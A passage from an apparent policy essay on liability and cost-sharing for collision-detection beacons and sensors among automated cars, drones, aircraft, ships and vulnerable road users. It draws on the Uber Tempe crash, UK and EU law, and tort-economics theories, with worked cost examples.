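In the Netherlands and France, a missing beacon would probably make little difference to a child's compensation claim, and in France the same would be true for any pedestrian or cyclist. Compulsory motor insurance pays most of these claims, so drivers as a group bear the cost through their premiums.

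Motorcyclists don't get this protection, because both laws treat them as users of motor vehicles. They are also the group manufacturers could most easily equip with transmitters, so they are the most vulnerable to the argument that they should have had one.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows how more than one party can be blamed when software does part of the driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel.

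The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk, in effect assuming that they would follow the jaywalking rules of the 1920s.

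At about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, the car was

19.7 m/s × 5.6 s ≈ 110 m

away when it first detected her. Firm braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But it recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

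Uber's software already had Herzberg's position. A beacon identifying her as a pedestrian might have corrected the software's label for her, but she would have needed one only because Uber's developers had not designed the software for people like her.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's distraction by a television programme on her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management, weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors, and said that drug use might have impaired Herzberg's judgment.

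In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with some of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so no civil court decided how much her conduct should have reduced the damages.

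### Rules for automated vehicles

Britain has tried to settle responsibility before self-driving vehicles become common. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself.

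In 2025 the government brought forward commercial pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. It planned to develop the detailed rules, including the principles, through consultations in between.

The benchmark may be less demanding than it looks. *Rai* concerned almost the same standard, and the judge held that a reasonably careful and competent driver might not have seen two women in dark clothes. A self-driving car that also missed them could match human drivers on that occasion, even if its lidar should have detected them. Ministers could prevent this by basing the principles on what the sensors can detect, with separate minimums for people who are hard for drivers to see.

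Compensation is more generous under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if the victim can't prove that anyone was careless. That would remove the obstacle that defeated Rai's claim. But the Act still allows deductions for contributory negligence, so an insurer could argue for paying less because a pedestrian wasn't carrying a beacon.

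In the United States, federal regulators set equipment standards and require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, while state law mostly decides who pays. States differ in how they treat a victim who was partly to blame. A cyclist who was 55% to blame, like the one in *Callier*, would recover 45% of the damages in California or Arizona. In many other states, anyone more than half to blame gets nothing. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, even a small share of the blame can defeat the claim.

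The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require them to detect and respond to pedestrians and cyclists, whether or not those people transmit anything. National law still decides most road claims. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will help victims who sue by letting courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. It also lets courts reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault.

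### Whether a missing transmitter has counted

No court or statute appears to have reduced an injured road user's compensation because they lacked a transmitter. The nearest examples come from aviation and sailing. The proposed American drone rule would take the right of way from pilots who don't broadcast their position, and investigators of the loss of the yacht Ouzo considered whether it had hoisted a radar reflector.

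A defendant who argued today that a cyclist should have carried a beacon would struggle to prove that it would have made a difference, since most cars couldn't have received its signal. This would be easier to prove if the car had a receiver, because its maker could use the car's records to show that it had braked for other cyclists who transmitted and might have braked for this one. The first person to lose money for lacking a beacon may therefore be someone hit by one of the few cars with a receiver.

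In Britain the change could begin without an Act of Parliament. The Highway Code already advises cyclists to wear light-coloured or fluorescent clothing. Ignoring this advice is not an offence in itself, but courts may consider it when deciding who was at fault. If ministers added a recommendation to carry beacons, insurers could cite it in claims.

Legislators can also block the argument in advance. Many American states stop defendants from using a missing seat belt to reduce the damages they owe, and others cap the reduction at 1% (Missouri), 5% (Michigan) or 15% (Wisconsin). No legislature appears to have passed a similar rule for beacons.

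## What would a fair division of the cost look like?

Liability law decides who pays after a crash, but somebody also has to buy the equipment that might prevent it. Arguments about that purchase often confuse who should carry the device with who should pay for it. A glider may be the cheapest place to put a transmitter, but that doesn't settle whether the pilot, the drone operator or the taxpayer should buy it. Under Australia's grants, pilots carried the devices and the government paid up to half the price.

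Arguments from efficiency mostly concern who should carry the equipment, while theories of fairness mostly concern who should pay.

### Harm in both directions

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Coase (1960) argued that restraining A to protect B harms A, so the choice is which harm to allow. By this reasoning, the danger a delivery drone poses to a glider isn't enough to show that the drone should be restrained, because restraining it would harm its operator.

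One of Coase's examples is an English case from the 1870s. A man rebuilt his house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, and his neighbour's chimneys began to smoke. The appeal judges blamed the neighbour for lighting the fires. Coase replied that both men caused the smoke, because removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped it. In the same way, a collision between a drone and a glider requires both aircraft.

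Coase then asked what would happen if the parties could bargain at no cost. Suppose a farmer can fence a field for $9 a year. Three stray cattle from next door destroy $6 of crops and four destroy $10, so the fence is worth building only when there are four. The owner of four cattle will buy the fence if the law makes him pay for damage, and the farmer will buy it if the law doesn't. The fence gets built in the same circumstances under either rule, so the law affects only who pays for it.

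Drone firms and pilots could occasionally bargain like this. A firm with a single depot beside a gliding club could buy beacons for 40 members at £650 each, or £26,000 in total, if that cost less than fitting sensors to its drones. But a carmaker can't negotiate with every pedestrian in a city, and a ferry company can't find the owners of all the yachts it might meet. Where bargaining is impractical, the cost usually stays with whoever the law assigns it to.

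Bargains also depend on what people can afford. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, pointed out that how much someone will pay for silence depends partly on their wealth, and that a right to silence is itself a form of wealth. A poor club might accept a bad deal that a rich one would refuse. Coase wanted to maximise the value of production, and he did not claim that doing so would divide that value fairly.

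### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a law professor, applied this reasoning to cases where bargaining is expensive, arguing that the law should put the cost of accidents on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent them most cheaply. Calabresi and Hirschoff later used the idea as a test for strict liability, under which a party must pay even if it wasn't careless.

As an example of how the rule works, suppose 20,000 aircraft lack beacons, which cost £650 each, and 10,000 drones could carry sensors costing £2,000 each.

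20,000 × £650 = £13 million for beacons

10,000 × £2,000 = £20 million for sensors

Beacons are cheaper, and a levy of £1,300 per drone would pay for all the beacons. With only 4,000 drones, the sensors would be cheaper, at £8 million. The two options cost the same at 6,500 drones.

The comparison so far assumes that both methods work perfectly. Suppose instead that 5% of the aircraft, or 1,000, have no working beacon at any given time, and that a drone's sensors detect 90% of the aircraft it meets. Suppose also that only a known 30% of the drones, such as those based near airfields, ever meet an aircraft without a working beacon.

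| Equipment | Cost with 10,000 drones | Cost with 4,000 drones | Share of encounters missed | Who goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacons only | £13 million | £13 million | 5% | The same 1,000 aircraft, every time |
| Sensors only | £20 million | £8 million | 10% | Any of the 20,000 aircraft, one time in ten |
| Beacons, and sensors on every drone | £33 million | £21 million | 0.5% | The same 1,000 aircraft, one time in ten |
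| Beacons, and sensors on 30% of drones | £19 million | £15.4 million | 0.5% | The same 1,000 aircraft, one time in ten |

Beacons alone miss fewer encounters than sensors alone, but all the misses involve the same 1,000 aircraft. If a regulator requires every drone to detect aircraft without beacons, every drone needs sensors, and beacons add £13 million to the cost. If it requires sensors only where drones are likely to meet such aircraft, combining the two costs slightly less than sensors alone with 10,000 drones, but nearly twice as much with 4,000.

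The lifetime of the equipment matters too. If beacons last ten years and drone sensors last three, beacons cost £1.3 million a year, which is less than sensors cost for either 10,000 drones (£6.7 million) or 4,000 (£2.7 million). But if each pilot would pay £50 a year to avoid the loss of privacy and the trouble of keeping a beacon charged, that adds £1 million a year to the cost of beacons, and sensors are cheaper if there are fewer than about 3,450 drones.

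When nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whichever party can most easily pay the other to fix the problem. Here that is the drone industry, because a few companies can compare prices and buy beacons in bulk, whereas 20,000 pilots would struggle to pool money for drone sensors. So even on efficiency alone, a regulator who is unsure which technology is cheaper has a reason to charge the drone companies and let them choose the technology.

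The companies would still need help to cooperate. A firm with 100 drones can equip its own fleet with sensors for £200,000 and would not spend £13 million on beacons that its competitors could also use. Calabresi and Melamed list the difficulty of excluding freeloaders among the costs of bargaining. A compulsory levy solves this problem by making every firm contribute.

### When both sides can prevent the accident

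The least-cost rule works best when only one party needs to act. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Shavell (1980) examined accidents that both parties can affect, such as those between drivers and pedestrians, and separated how carefully people act from how much of the activity they do.

If drivers pay only when they are careless, they will drive carefully but too much, because they don't pay for the extra risk of each journey. Pedestrians bear the remaining losses, so they will take care and walk less. If drivers pay for every accident that isn't the pedestrian's fault, they will drive less, but pedestrians will walk more than is efficient. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

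A liability rule alone can't be efficient, but Shavell notes that a negligence rule combined with a tax on how much the injurer does could be. As a made-up example, if one drone flight in ten million caused someone else a loss of £2 million, the right tax would be 20p a flight. The government wouldn't have to give the money to the victims, but it could spend it on their beacons.

Discouraging people from walking sounds perverse, and discouraging a child from walking to school would be. Shavell's formula counts the benefits of walking, and he says the choice between the two rules depends on whose activity it is more important to reduce. But he sets aside questions of distribution at the start. His argument supports a levy on drones or automated cars, but it doesn't show that pilots or pedestrians deserve the money.

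### Who imposes the risk

The legal scholar George Fletcher thought that economic reasoning left out the relationship between the two people involved. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he proposed that victims have a right to compensation for risks "greater in degree and different in order" from those they impose in return. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other compensation unless one of the aircraft is flown carelessly. An aircraft poses a risk to the houses below that they don't pose to it, so its owner should pay for the damage if it crashes.

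Fletcher was writing about who pays for injuries, but his principle can reasonably be extended to the cost of preventing them, because he treats compensation as a substitute for the equal security that everyone is entitled to. A beacon or sensor might preserve a pilot's security, which money can't restore once the pilot is dead.

Two gliders or two container ships endanger each other equally, so it is fair for each owner to pay for FLARM or AIS. A parcel drone can kill a glider pilot, while the glider can only destroy the drone, so the drone's operator should pay. In discussing whether drivers should pay higher car prices to compensate bystanders hurt by defective cars, Fletcher wrote that motoring as a whole imposes a one-sided risk on pedestrians.

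Private pilots who fly near busy airports should pay at least part of the cost of being detectable there, because even a small aeroplane can endanger an airliner, as the collision with a Piper over Cerritos showed. By the same reasoning, a glider pilot flying far from any airliner would be exempt.

Fletcher also argues, unusually, that careless victims lose their compensation when their conduct puts the defendant at excessive risk, which makes the two parties' risks equal again. A cyclist without a beacon puts the driver at no extra risk, so on Fletcher's reasoning a court has no ground for reducing the cyclist's damages over the missing beacon. English courts, however, do reduce damages for a missing seat belt, which endangers nobody else in most crashes.

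Fletcher admitted that it can be hard to say when two risks are of the same kind. He asked, without answering, whether a driver and a cyclist impose the same kind of risk on each other. He also wondered whether a risk counts as mutual if only half the community takes part in the activity. Most adults both drive and walk, so they arguably impose about as much risk as they receive, but children never drive, and neither do most blind people.

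The philosopher Adam Slavny argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (2024) that the principle has no compelling moral basis and that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. This objection matters most for glider pilots who could easily afford a beacon. It matters less for pedestrians, because a child can do little to avoid a car beyond taking ordinary care and gets little benefit from the car being there. Slavny and Fletcher would probably reach the same conclusion about the child for different reasons.

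### Who benefits

Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that accident law should focus more on dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating also observes that judges often justify making businesses pay for accidents on grounds of fairness, although most scholars of the subject prefer economic explanations.

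This principle casts doubt on how the United States paid for ADS-B, because the FAA expected general aviation to pay far more than it gained. The airlines and others who gained most should have paid for more of the small-aircraft equipment than the rebates covered. The AIS rule at sea was fairer, because the ships that had to transmit also received other ships' signals.

One objection is that the person at risk benefits most from not being hit. A beacon may save the glider pilot's life, while the drone company avoids losing a drone and getting some bad publicity. By this argument, the pilot should pay nearly everything, and pedestrians should pay for the whole system.

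The objection depends on what counts as a benefit. If a company creates a new danger for someone, a device that removes the danger only makes that person as safe as they were before. The company and its customers get the benefit of the delivery business. But a beacon that also helps glider pilots avoid other crewed aircraft gives them a new benefit. If half the safety gain in the hypothetical example came from fewer collisions between crewed aircraft, the aircraft owners as a group and the drone operators as a group would each owe £6.5 million, or £325 per aircraft and £650 per drone.

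### Who arrived first

Measuring benefits against the situation before drones seems to give earlier users of the airspace a privilege, and many of them openly claim it. Pilots were flying low over farmland before anyone proposed delivering parcels there, so they think the newcomers should pay.

Being first gives only a weak moral claim, however. Coase discusses a confectioner in London who had used one noisy mortar for more than 60 years. A doctor moved in next door, built a consulting room against the kitchen wall eight years later, then sued over the noise and won. Coase dismissed a legal doctrine based on long use as "about as relevant as the colour of the judge's eyes" and thought the order of arrival economically irrelevant.

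A strict first-come rule would also have awkward results. It would favour pedestrians over cars, but it would make a new gliding club pay to avoid an established drone route. Electric wheelchair users would owe something to motorists, because cars were on the road first. And if beacons became normal, anyone who started cycling later would count as a newcomer to a system designed around beacons.

Owners of old aircraft still have a narrower claim to fair warning. The owner of a 40-year-old glider bought an aircraft that was allowed to fly without electrical power, whereas a new drone, car or glider can have the equipment built in. That is a good reason to exempt old aircraft for a while, or to pay for their conversion, but it doesn't entitle owners to fly without a beacon for ever.

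### Who can afford it, and who can't take part

Under an ability-to-pay principle, Wing's parent company would buy beacons for glider pilots because it could easily afford them. The same principle would make the owner of a business jet buy sensors for a charity that delivers medicine by drone. Ability to pay is a poor basis for allocating the whole cost because it does not depend on who created the danger. It works better as a limit on what a rule can require. Whoever ought to pay in principle, people should not have to choose between a £5,000 installation and giving up flying, or between buying a transmitter and giving up cycling to work.

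Giving out free beacons would solve only part of the problem on the road. Young children and people with dementia may lose or forget them, and people who sleep outside may have nowhere to charge them. Some people will always be without one, including many of those least able to protect themselves in other ways. Giving priority to the worse off means first funding ways to detect these people without beacons, even if spending the same money on beacons for others would prevent slightly more injuries.

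One objection is that relying on better sensors instead of beacons can lead to more deaths overall. If beacons for commuters would prevent ten deaths and better sensors only nine, someone has to explain the additional death to a family. There is no neat answer to this, but the difference is hard to measure in practice, and sensors protect everyone in view, including commuters whose beacons have dead batteries. A carmaker can also make up for poor sensors by making its cars drive more slowly, which requires nothing of pedestrians.

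The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from individual rights instead of total costs and benefits. In his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Because society could hardly function if each person had to agree to each tiny risk, he judges the arrangement as a whole. Regulators would then ask what a glider pilot or pedestrian gets from it. A pilot who has to transmit to drones, but receives no warning of them and pays full price for the beacon, could fairly object that the system works to somebody else's advantage.

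### Two official ethics reports

Two groups of government-appointed experts have considered fairness on roads with automated cars. The German transport ministry (BMVI) published the earlier group's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in 2017. The group's 14 members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of Germany's main motoring club and a Catholic bishop, but no representative of a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation. They nonetheless agreed that designers should make vehicles pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and that the people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

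The commission was wary of forcing people to join a network. It called a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable if it reduced a person to a "mere network element", and it had the same doubts about connecting all vehicles if that could allow total surveillance. Both rules concern drivers and their vehicles, but the worry is greater for a pedestrian who only wants to cross the street.

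However, the commission did not reject equipment for people outside the car. It wanted designers to use every option for avoiding critical situations, and its examples include signals for people at risk, better brakes, intelligent roads and limits on where the vehicles may drive. A voluntary beacon would fit within these rules.

The European Commission's expert group recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020) that automated vehicles adapt to vulnerable road users instead of expecting those users to adapt to new dangers. Regulators could compare each group's share of deaths with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the time and 10% of the deaths, for example, carmakers might have to give them more space or slow down near them. The group also considered it unjust to impose an undue burden on people without adequate compensation.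 That objection would apply to a compulsory beacon that the wearer has to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues weaken the recommendation by applying it only where a vehicle can detect the people concerned accurately and reliably. A carmaker could argue that it owes no special caution to people its cars detect badly, who need it most. The group partly closes this gap by also recommending that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from a suitable benchmark of conventional driving, and that each new model and software update meet this test separately. Less congestion or pollution can't make up for more injuries.

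Even this test depends on how a regulator defines the categories. Suppose that beacons halve the risk for the 90% of cyclists who carry one, while careless design raises it by 20% for the rest. The average risk becomes

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.57

of what it was. Cyclists as a whole are 43% safer, so the carmaker passes, although one cyclist in ten is in more danger than before. Regulators would have to count people without beacons as a category of their own to notice.

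### Where the principles agree

The table applies five of the principles to typical encounters. Each entry names the party that should bear most of the cost of detection.

| Encounter | Least-cost avoider | Reciprocity | Beneficiary pays | Newcomer pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two container ships | Both | Both | Both | Neither | Both |
| Container ship and yacht | Both: the yacht transmits and the ship displays | Ship | Both | Ship | Ship |
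| Airliner and small aeroplane near an airport | Both: each transmits and receives | Both | Mostly the airline | Unclear | Airline |
| Parcel drone and glider | Depends on the number of drones | Drone operator | Mostly the drone operator | Drone operator | Usually the drone operator |
| Automated car and motorcyclist | Probably both | Mostly the carmaker | Both | Carmaker | Usually the carmaker |
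| Automated car and child | Carmaker | Carmaker | Carmaker | Carmaker | Carmaker |

All five columns give the same answer for the child and nearly the same answer for two large ships, the encounter the AIS rule handles best. The main difference is between the least-cost column and the others. Some of that difference disappears when regulators separate carrying a beacon from paying for it, since a glider pilot can carry a beacon that drone operators bought.

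Moving money can't solve the rest. A pilot who gets a free beacon still has to charge it and gives up some privacy. A cyclist behind a lorry is still hidden from a car's own sensors, and the practical options there are a beacon, a roadside unit or slower traffic. The reciprocity principle favours making drivers slow down or fund the roadside unit, while the least-cost principle might favour the beacon on a fast rural road where few people cycle.

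### Levies, rebates and a duty to listen

A levy on drones with rebates for beacons follows from separating the two questions. It also fits Shavell's argument for a tax on activity if operators pay per flight. A flat £1,300 per drone would charge a volunteer search team as much as a company that flies all day. The £13 million in the hypothetical example, spread over ten million flights, would come to £1.30 a flight. This charge would have the same problem of advance funding as the levy suggested in Britain.

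A levy can also fail if it exempts drones that already have sensors. Their operators will ask for an exemption, which seems fair. But if 4,000 of the 10,000 drones are exempt, the remaining 6,000 owe about £2,170 each, more than the £2,000 price of sensors. Their owners then fit sensors too, and nobody is left to pay for the beacons. A discount would work better than a full exemption, because beacons still help drones with sensors detect gliders at a greater distance.

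If the law requires a device, rebates should cover the full price of a basic one. A partial refund like the one Britain used to offer suits a voluntary scheme, but under a compulsory one it would leave pilots paying much of the price themselves. Rebates should also cover people who bought a suitable device early, since otherwise the scheme rewards owners who waited.

A duty to listen is the easiest of these policies to justify. Anyone who operates a machine that relies on beacons would have to receive and respond to the signals that people in that area may lawfully use. All the principles support it, because a beacon that nobody receives costs its owner money and protects no one. It would close the gap that AOPA found in the American drone proposal and the one that lets ships' crews filter out yachts.

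The duty is cheap when one device can receive several formats. Suppose 5,000 glider pilots have FLARM, and 10,000 drones need a FLARM receiver at £100 per drone. Equipping the drones would cost £1 million, while buying every pilot a second beacon would cost £3.25 million. FLARM's low-powered signal has a shorter range, so fast drones might still need something better. On the road, the duty would have to wait for a settled radio standard, or carmakers would install receivers for beacons that soon become obsolete.

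### A minimum standard of unaided detection

A duty to listen for signals does not protect people who send none. Regulators could require every automated vehicle, drone or ship to detect a set range of people and craft without their help, at the speeds and in the places where it operates. The tests would include a child, a wheelchair user moving backwards, a road worker in reflective strips, a motorcycle at night, a glider and an unlit rowing boat. The operator would pay for the sensors needed to pass.

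Drone companies object that small drones can't carry the equipment, and a rule that nobody can meet would amount to a ban. But the standard could let operators choose their method, such as using ground radar around a depot, flying only in shielded places where crewed aircraft really don't go, or flying more slowly. Cars can likewise slow down where a parked van might hide a child.

Small drone operators have a better complaint, because they would pay more per flight than Amazon or Wing. A regulator could let them share ground sensors or give them more time to comply. It should be more reluctant to lower the standard itself, because a small company's drone is no less dangerous to a pilot who meets it. Tests should also exclude beacons. If a carmaker could pass with the radio receiver switched on and every dummy transmitting, the test would not show whether its cars can detect people without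 beacons.

This policy is the only one of the five that protects people who can't carry a device, so it is hard to give up. It also costs the most, and might fail a strict cost-benefit test where nearly everyone already transmits. A regulator could keep much of the protection for less money with the combination in the hypothetical example, which puts sensors on the 30% of drones that fly near unequipped aircraft. But the regulator would need good evidence about where those aircraft fly, and the American drone committee got this wrong for crop dusters.

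### Legal penalties and limits on data

Calabresi and Melamed describe three ways of protecting a right. Under a *property rule*, others must buy the right from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they may take it if they pay a price the state sets. If the right is *inalienable*, the holder can't sell it.

A pilot's priority over drones is a right of this kind. The American proposal would take it without compensation from pilots who don't transmit, and let them recover it by buying a beacon. A levy on the drone industry to pay for the beacons would be closer to a liability rule, because the industry would be paying for the change. There is a case for making pedestrians' right to be detected inalienable. Otherwise an insurer or a delivery firm could offer a small discount to people who give up any claim if they are hit without a beacon, and those who accepted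 would mostly be poor.

If the law banned penalties for lacking a device, pilots without one would keep their right of way, and courts could not cut an injured person's damages for not carrying one. People would still have a powerful reason to carry beacons for their own safety, which weakens the objection that fewer would buy them. A glider pilot is unlikely to leave a free beacon at home because the law would compensate the family if the pilot died. Shavell's model does suggest that full compensation weakens victims' reasons to be careful, but courts could still reduce damages for recklessness, such as riding without lights on a dark road.

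A ban on going without a transmitter should apply to those who put others at risk by doing so. It is reasonable to keep an aeroplane without a transponder away from a major airport, or to fine its pilot, because it endangers a planeload of other people. That reason doesn't apply to a walker without a transmitter, who endangers almost nobody else.

Limits on data use would reduce the loss of privacy, the one burden that a levy can't refund. A law could allow people to use beacon signals only to prevent collisions, investigate accidents and carry out rescues. It could also require anonymous codes where identification isn't necessary. Similarly, the German commission held that drivers should control their vehicle data and have a real alternative to sharing it.

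Under such a law, airports, tax offices, journalists and the people who catch illegal fishing boats would lose a convenient tool. Some of these uses, such as fisheries enforcement, deserve to continue. A government that wants to track trawlers can openly require tracking devices for that purpose and defend the requirement to the crews who have to comply. It has a much weaker case for using a device that a cyclist or glider pilot bought for safety.
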